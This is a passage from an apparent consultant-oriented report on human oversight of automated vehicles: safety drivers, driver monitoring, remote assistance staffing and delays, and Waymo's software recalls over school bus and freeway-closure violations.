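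Uber could have found out how she behaved. A camera recorded every test driver, but managers checked the video infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at her recordings before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a performance reward a few months earlier. A supervisor who checked ten random moments from a drive like her last one would have had about a 98% chance of catching her looking down at least once, and would typically have caught her three or four times.

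The company had also removed a safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and provided a tablet to make recording easier. Using one person per car let it run more cars. After the crash, it restored the second person and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time.

The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so a company should plan for it.

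In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November the county attorney had still not decided whether to charge the driver, according to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019). A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her case fits Elish's moral crumple zone only in part, because she could have prevented the death and chose to watch something else. But Uber had designed the job, removed her colleague and did not watch the videos, and nobody from the company faced charges.

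### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

Crash investigations give little idea of what ordinary supervision is like. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues used interviews with 103 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an early version of Tesla's system for city streets as well as highways. The Zoom interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers set aside four in German and analysed the other 99.

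To assess tracking, they looked at four safety features. For each passage about a feature, they asked whether the feature had worked as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. More than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Passages about emergency braking and collision warnings were mixed. One driver was grateful that the car had braked for a vehicle he hadn't noticed, but others complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for nothing, or said that it would have driven over debris.

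To assess tracing, the researchers asked whether drivers knew their duties, were ready to act and accepted responsibility. In the coded answers, 39 drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they kept one on it. For 28 drivers, readiness to correct the car depended on the system. They were typically more alert with FSD Beta, which they trusted less, than with Autopilot on a highway. Nineteen drivers explicitly agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility. Several admitted to putting weight on the wheel to imitate a hand.

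Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully met the conditions for meaningful human control. The finding about tracing is the more worrying one, because drivers who knew the rules and accepted the blame still relaxed when the car drove well. A signed statement of responsibility is therefore weak evidence of supervision.

The counts show how many people mentioned something, so they don't measure how often it happens on the road. The participants came from online Tesla groups, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. Participants may also have overstated how careful they were. In applying the test, the researchers treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla's instructions do, so the study couldn't show whether someone at Tesla understood the system better and should have answered for it.

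*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, found that drivers can feel safe even when the car does not do what they want. Drivers described feeling safe in 26 passages about braking, but in seven of those the car had not braked as they wanted. Some felt safe because they could override it. One kept a foot on the accelerator nearly all the time to cancel any sudden braking. That habit prevents a rear-end collision when the braking is unnecessary, but could cause a crash when it is needed.

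### A simulator that fails without warning

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared what drivers felt with what they did. Twenty-four people used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. Participants could only steer. In every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would hit the rider unless the participant intervened.

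Each participant drove four runs with each of two kinds of automation. In shared control, the person and the software both steered all the time, and each could sense the other's force on the wheel. In traded control, the software stopped steering when the person pushed hard enough, and began to take over again about a second after the person relaxed. After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

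Shared control produced faster reactions to the failure, gentler steering forces and a larger safety margin to the motorcyclist. This is reasonable evidence that drivers who stay partly involved in steering are better prepared to take over when the system fails. Some participants found the takeovers in traded control abrupt and had to readjust to the car each time.

The ratings were a poor guide to performance. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and the data confirmed only one. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Another link was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, as slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. If none of the 15 links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one significant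 result. The confirmed link (p = 0.001) remains significant after correcting for this, but the unexpected one (p = 0.014) doesn't, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The participants were aged 23 to 36, most were students or academics, and they knew that the automation might cause a collision. It failed every couple of minutes, whereas a commuter may go months without a failure. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how quickly a bored driver will react.

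George and colleagues accept that a feeling of control doesn't prove that a driver has it. Conversely, Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, warns that behaviour alone can't establish tracing. A consultant therefore needs both the driving data and conversations with drivers. One of the propositions Suryana offered for debate with the dissertation is that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a system that makes its driver feel safe also weakens the sense of responsibility it relies on as a safeguard.

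### Cameras and warnings

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The older method measures small forces on the steering wheel. It detects a hand or a weight on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. After the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the safety board found that Tesla's version "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement", as Raji and Dobbe report.

The newer method uses a camera aimed at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are closed. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then adds a sound or a vibration, and may then slow down, stop and prevent the driver from turning the automation back on.

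In track and road tests published in 2022, the American Automobile Association found that camera systems warned a distracted driver about 50 seconds sooner on average than wheel sensors did, though drivers could still fool both kinds. Even with a camera, a car at 65 mph still travels about 218 metres if the system allows five seconds of looking away and the driver then needs 2.5 seconds to respond.

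Warnings can also teach drivers to do just enough to stop the warnings. In 2024 the IIHS published a study of 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated, but they did not become reliably attentive between warnings. The institute also rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems that year and found 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

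In a 2018 test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, then mostly at Volvo, reminders kept 76 drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel through about half an hour of nearly perfect automation. The car then failed to avoid an object ahead, and 21 of the drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. A camera can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they understand that they need to act. Suryana and colleagues report that Ford's BlueCruise, which monitors drivers by camera, has been involved in fatal collisions in which neither the driver nor the system responded adequately to a visible obstacle.

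### Recalls, investigations and a verdict

Regulators and courts have responded to weak supervision in Tesla's cars. In December 2023 the company recalled nearly all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, after a federal investigation into whether the system did enough to keep drivers engaged. A software update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks, including suspension for repeated misuse.

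NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash and owners could reverse part of the remedy. In October 2025 it began investigating FSD in about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

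In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control while the automatic steering stayed on. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

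The jury's decision shows that a manual telling drivers to stay alert may not transfer all the responsibility to them, although one verdict doesn't bind other courts and the facts were unusual. A consultant who knows how drivers misuse a feature should put that in writing, since a company that ignores a foreseeable misuse is in a weaker position than one that never learned of it.

### The crashes that takeovers prevent

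Supporters of driver supervision can fairly object that all these examples are failures. When a driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash to investigate, so crash reports are weak evidence of how often supervision works.

Waymo published some of the best evidence for this view in 2020. Its test cars had driven about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained driver at the wheel, and had been in 18 collisions or minor contacts. The company then simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had done nothing, and found 29 more collisions or contacts. On these figures, the drivers prevented more than 60% of the total. The result depends on Waymo's simulator, including its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

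These were paid specialists, working limited shifts under supervision. The evidence about private owners is less encouraging. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data reported finding little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, although automatic emergency braking clearly does. Owners correct many of their cars' mistakes, but many of those mistakes would not have happened without the automation, so a count of successful takeovers can't show that an owner supervising the automation is safer than an ordinary driver.

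### When to count on the driver

A safety case may include the driver as a safeguard if the consultant can answer yes to these questions:

- Does the hazard stay visible long enough for a slow driver, as well as an average one, to respond and stop?
- Does the car give a clear alert, or is the mistake obvious without one?
- Have drivers practised this kind of takeover recently?
- Does somebody check random recordings of drivers and act on what they find?
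- Has anyone measured how often drivers miss this kind of failure when they don't expect it?

Few clients can answer yes to the last question, because the measurement is expensive. A driver can be surprised only once, so each test needs a new person. By the rule of three, a developer that wants to show with 95% confidence that drivers miss no more than 1% of failures needs about 300 people, all of whom must respond in time. A developer without such data should not assume that drivers will catch 99% of failures. The 28% failure rate among drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment is a more cautious starting point for a silent failure after a long uneventful drive.

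For the invented operator's two-week road tests, the consultant should ask for two people in each of the 20 cars, short shifts, random video checks and an independent emergency braking system that stays enabled. These measures protect the public during the test, but they don't make the tested version safer once the driver gets out. If safety drivers prevented three collisions in 56,000 miles, the release manager has to count them as collisions the driverless car would have had.

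## Relying on remote helpers

Without a safety driver on board, a car that needs help on the road depends on people in an office, sometimes on another continent. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a network, while a remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path as the car keeps driving itself.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers which of these jobs their staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its helpers can only advise. Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility gave similar answers. Tesla's helpers may drive a car as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and can't go faster than 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it has no remote drivers, but its letter also describes a tool that lets specially trained staff make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off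 a fast road. Nobody had yet used the tool outside training. Moving a car this way is close to driving it, so a consultant should check which commands a helper can send rather than rely on the job title.

### One request, step by step

The companies' letters describe roughly the same sequence:

1. **Trigger.** The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. A Waymo car may ask for help even when it could confidently go on. A Motional car first comes to a safe stop, then sends a proposed plan with its request.
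2. **Assignment.** Software passes the request to a free helper with the right training. Waymo's helpers don't watch particular cars, and return to a common pool after each answer.
3. **View.** Motional's helpers see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin. Zoox's helpers can also see what the car intends to do.
4. **Answer.** The helper answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path. Waymo gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds".
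5. **Check.** The car compares a suggested path with its current surroundings and may refuse or delay it. In one Waymo video, the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the path.

Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a helper answers. A consultant therefore needs to know both how many requests the cars make and how many answers change what a car does. No company would disclose how often its helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The rate of 4.9 requests per 1,000 miles for Waymo's California cars measures only requests, not how often the answers change what a car does.

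Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This suggests that its cars have learned to get around obstacles, but a smaller share doesn't show how far the total number of requests has fallen.

After a collision, an alert from a Waymo car should reach a helper in about 100 milliseconds, but the car pulls over with or without the helper's confirmation. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, so a consultant should ask how Waymo's car makes sure that nobody is underneath it before pulling over.

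### Location, delay and awareness of the scene

The letters and the companies' later answers to Markey's staff show how much practice varies:

| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |
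| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to helper, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | Not disclosed |

Delay matters most for remote driving. Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive in a simulator with added delay, and reported in 2019 that about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. A car travels 4 metres in that time at 30 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, which is a good reason for a low speed limit like Tesla's.

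Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. It criticises Waymo's overseas centres partly because their signals take two-thirds longer, a difference of a tenth of a second. That hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds and the car checks its surroundings again before acting. The helpers' knowledge of local traffic rules is a more serious question. About half of Waymo's helpers are in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence, though the company says it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive.

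It also takes time to understand a scene. In a 2017 experiment by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, 34 people watched animated traffic clips lasting from one to 20 seconds, then placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road. Their placements became more accurate as the clips got longer, up to about seven to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The experiment was about drivers taking over from automation, so it is only indirect evidence about remote helpers. But much like those drivers, a helper who opens a request hasn't seen the minute before it. A few seconds may be enough to tell whether a lane is blocked, but not whether a gap in moving traffic is large enough. Helpers should therefore answer questions about stationary things and let the car decide when to move.

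### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human-driven car went past. The helper, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, making six vehicles in all. Nobody crashed. (Waymo had already recalled its software over similar violations,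 and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened a new investigation in November.)

The car had done the right thing until a remote helper, who had the power to change what it did, misjudged the scene and told it something false. Anyone who counts human involvement as a safeguard would have counted this request for help as one.

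Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified, but the event also shows a limit to checking advice for danger. The car may well have had a clear path past the bus, in which case a check for collisions would have found nothing to reject. The helper had supplied a fact, and if the car was unsure about that fact itself, it had no reliable way to test the answer. Waymo's cars also ask questions when they are fairly confident, so the helper's answer may have replaced a correct judgement, though the NTSB's account doesn't settle this.

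Markey's office also asked whether the helper had a US licence and whether network delay had made the picture out of date. Neither seems a likely explanation. The helper worked at a Waymo site in Michigan, and a delay of a quarter of a second is too short to matter when the lights and stop arms stayed active. The helper may have had a poor image, hurried or pressed the wrong button. The question put to the helper may also have contributed, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off.

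Suppose the invented operator's helpers receive queries about 1,000 buses with active signals a year and wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. The cars would illegally pass ten buses a year. If a second helper had to agree, and the two made mistakes independently, the number would fall to one every ten years. But if half the mistakes came from images that would mislead anyone, it would still be about five a year. A safer rule is for the car to wait, whatever the helper says, until the bus has moved off or the car's sensors clearly show that the signals are off. This delays the passenger by a minute or two.

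The wording of the car's question would also matter at the funeral procession. If the car asks "Is the junction clear?", a helper who sees the gap behind the ninth car may truthfully answer "Yes". Asking "Should I wait for this line of vehicles?" would give the helper a reason to notice the hearse.

An operator can easily measure helpers' error rates by mixing test requests with known answers into the ordinary queue. Waymo scores its helpers on correctness and handling time. Scoring speed may encourage them to answer before they have looked properly, so the consultant should ask for a separate error rate on questions where a wrong answer lets the car go ahead.

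### How many helpers are enough

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Waymo declined to give Markey this ratio, saying it was confidential, but anyone can calculate it from those two figures.

The ratio is a poor measure of how busy the helpers are. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week. At the California rate, it would have made 19,600 requests a week, and 70 helpers on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Each helper on duty would have received a request every 36 minutes on average. Either Waymo keeps a large reserve, or the published rate leaves out much of the work, such as checking for dirty cabins or dealing with the police after a collision. A consultant should find out what counts as a request before using anyone's figures.

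The number of helpers who are busy at once is:

busy helpers = cars on the road × requests per car-hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

At the California rate, the invented operator gets only 335 requests a day, which one person could handle in an average hour. But it needs enough staff for busier hours. Suppose each of its 200 cars makes two requests an hour, and each takes 30 seconds:

200 × 2 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 3.3 helpers

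Four helpers would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 30 seconds with four helpers and under two seconds with six.

Now suppose something goes wrong across the city. Each car asks 20 questions for every hour it drives, and the questions are harder, so each takes a minute:

200 × 20 × 60 ÷ 3,600 = 67 helpers

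With only six helpers on duty, most of the fleet would stop. Six helpers can give six answers a minute, and a car drives for about three minutes after each answer before it needs another, so only about 18 of the 200 cars would be moving at any moment. The other 182 would each wait about half an hour unless they could resolve their questions themselves. The fleet would be close to this state within ten minutes.

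Doubling the staff to 12 would keep only 36 cars moving. If each car needed help twice an hour instead of 20 times, the original six helpers could keep nearly 180 moving, even if each answer took a minute.

### The San Francisco power failure

This happened on a larger scale on 20 December 2025, when a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a helper. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

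The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

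Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That is fair in that the cars apparently behaved as Waymo had designed them to, but the rule about requesting confirmation was part of that design. Waymo says it introduced the rule out of caution early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller power failures. Waymo had not adjusted it enough for a much larger fleet whose cars would all request confirmation at once.

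More helpers would have solved only part of the problem. The power failure also disrupted mobile phone networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and a helper can't answer a car that has lost its connection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Smith notes that somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

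Waymo paused its service that day, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power failures, so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively". It also said it would revise its confirmation rules and emergency plans.

Requiring fewer confirmations reduces the number of human decisions but may still improve control, because a helper who can't answer for half an hour has no useful influence over the car. The city also wants its streets clear. The risk is that the confirmations sometimes caught real mistakes. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may ignore an officer. Before approving a similar change, a consultant should ask for paired test scenes showing the same dark junction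 with and without an officer. The operator should also decide in advance how long the queue of requests can get before the service stops accepting new passengers.

### Rules for remote staff

California's rules of April 2026 require remote drivers to hold a state permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can continue to use assistants in the Philippines. Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from police and fire crews. The requirements apply to commercial services as well as tests, under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

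Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. The rule addresses the 53-minute call, but a company could answer every call on time and still take an hour to move the car.

The rules are weaker on staffing. In a January 2026 draft, California DMV (2026) required companies to explain how they set the number of assistants who must be available, but it set no minimum. A consultant can ask to see this explanation and check whether it covers a city-wide power failure. The limits on working hours apply only to people who remotely drive heavy trucks. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

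Markey's office found that the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Germany has had a national law since 2021 that requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless cars, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. This makes it easier to trace a decision to someone, but a supervisor can still approve a bad proposal, just as the helper in Michigan gave a wrong answer.

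California also requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long each one lasted and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then moves off once a remote assistant answers, the definition apparently doesn't cover it. Many of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco may have ended this way, so a consultant should ask the operator to count such stops separately.

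## Correcting and halting the fleet after release

Some faults appear only after hundreds of cars have started carrying passengers. The operator then has to find the fault, fix it in every car and confirm that the fix worked. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether the cars may keep driving.

All the cars run the same version, so they share its faults. Suppose the invented operator's 500 cars together illegally pass a stopped school bus once a week. That averages one violation per car in nearly ten years, so an engineer who studied any single car would see nothing wrong. A fine can change how a person drives. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's school bus cameras do it again. Fining one robotaxi doesn't change how any of them drive, but the operator can change how they all drive by releasing one corrected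 version.

### From a report to a corrected version

A correction normally goes through six steps:

1. **Report.** A police citation, a complaint, a bus camera or the operator's own monitoring reveals bad driving.
2. **Log search.** Engineers search the whole fleet's logs for the same behaviour.
3. **Diagnosis.** They work out what caused it and which version introduced it.
4. **Change.** They retrain a network, alter the code or maps, or narrow the operating domain.
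5. **Staged rollout.** A few cars receive the new version first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.
6. **Check.** Engineers compare how often the behaviour occurred before and after the change.

The new UN rules will require this kind of monitoring where they apply. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects a safety defect must also file a recall with NHTSA, describing the defect and the remedy. The word "recall" is misleading here, because the cars can receive new software without leaving service. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) carries a correction because an earlier version said Waymo was taking almost 4,000 cars off the road.

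### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its school bus recall to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus might wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

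On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the federal investigation opened on 17 October in response to a news report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

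Austin had better records, because its school district had put cameras on all 519 buses. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and the cars received a correction between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that there had been five more violations since then. The lawyer demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's transport director said that Waymo "disagreed".

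Four days later Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), mentions 19 incidents in the city. She asked whether the company would stop during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall but said its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 cars, all of which had received the correction more than three weeks earlier.

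In early December the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car drove through an oncoming lane as a child was about to cross the street to a waiting bus. A car passed another bus on 12 January after a remote helper gave it a wrong answer, and the district reported an incident with a special-needs bus two days later. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, while Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

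On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 cars, to find out whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said it had corrected every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total confidential.

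St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and favoured more discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating.

### One fix for several causes

The correction may have worked as Waymo described without ending the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to a district spokesman quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. At least eight therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't traced. The helper's mistake in January was a different problem. If any of Atlanta's nine incidents happened before 20 August 2025, that day's release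 can't have caused them.

Some of the five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. A consultant should therefore ask for a list of every known incident, with its cause and the software version the car was running.

NHTSA stated that most incidents came after the correction, so the problem continued, but the correction may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car was updated, and roughly 35 school weeks then passed before the recall query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and only a bare majority of incidents came after the correction, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters.

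Waymo's reply is also strong evidence that something changed. Austin recorded more than one violation a week in autumn 2025. Even counting only from the end of March, about 20 school weeks passed before Waymo made its statement. At one citation a week, the chance of none in 20 weeks is about one in 500 million. The cause could have been a later version, a change in where the cars drive, or less thorough enforcement. NHTSA is asking whether the November 2025 correction worked, while Waymo is describing how its cars behave now, so both could be right.

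Violations can go uncited, though. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event it linked to the fault, and that event did not lead to a citation. According to Koopman, Atlanta relies on people happening to see violations.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that he was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman mentions a rough estimate that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. Neither says how often Waymo's cars in Austin encounter a stopped bus, which we would need to know to settle the disagreement.

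### How long a clean record has to be

A few weeks without a violation can easily be luck. The formula for crash-free miles also works for weeks: at λ violations per week, the chance of n weeks without one is e^(−λn). Suppose the invented operator had one violation a week before its correction:

| School weeks without a violation | Chance if nothing changed | Chance if the rate halved | Chance if the rate fell by 90% |
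|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |
| 12 | Under 0.001% | 0.2% | 30% |

Three weeks without a failure are fairly good evidence that the correction had some effect, but poor evidence that it had enough. If it only halved the failure rate, there would still be a more than one in five chance of seeing no failures in three weeks. That chance falls to 5% over six weeks, but by then the next version is due.

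Nobody could tell from the early Austin figures whether the correction had helped. The school district counted 19 violations in about 13 school weeks up to 20 November, or roughly 1.5 a week, and five more in about five school weeks by mid-January. If nothing had changed, we would expect about seven in the second period, with a 30% chance of five or fewer.

A school holiday without violations, even a whole summer, is no evidence that the correction worked, because no school buses are running. If two of the three clean weeks fall in the Christmas holiday, the operator has one week of evidence, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no violations in that week even if the correction did nothing. It's better to count encounters with stopped buses than weeks, because that also accounts for the fleet growing or moving to other streets.

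By the same arithmetic, a short test can easily miss a rare fault. If two cars each encounter a stopped bus 50 times in four hours, and the fault appears once in 1,000 encounters, the test has a 90% chance of missing it. The test could still be useful for checking that the cars recognise different makes of bus.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second series of recalls concerned roadworks. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

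Waymo gives two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June recall covered 3,871 cars. New software improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and slowed a car that might be in one. Waymo began sending it out on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the cars by 29 June.

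Waymo's cars had further incidents in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway.

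On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101, but also took its cars off freeways in other states to "evaluate our performance".

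Waymo announced two recalls of 4,488 cars each on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy, so the cars stayed off freeways.

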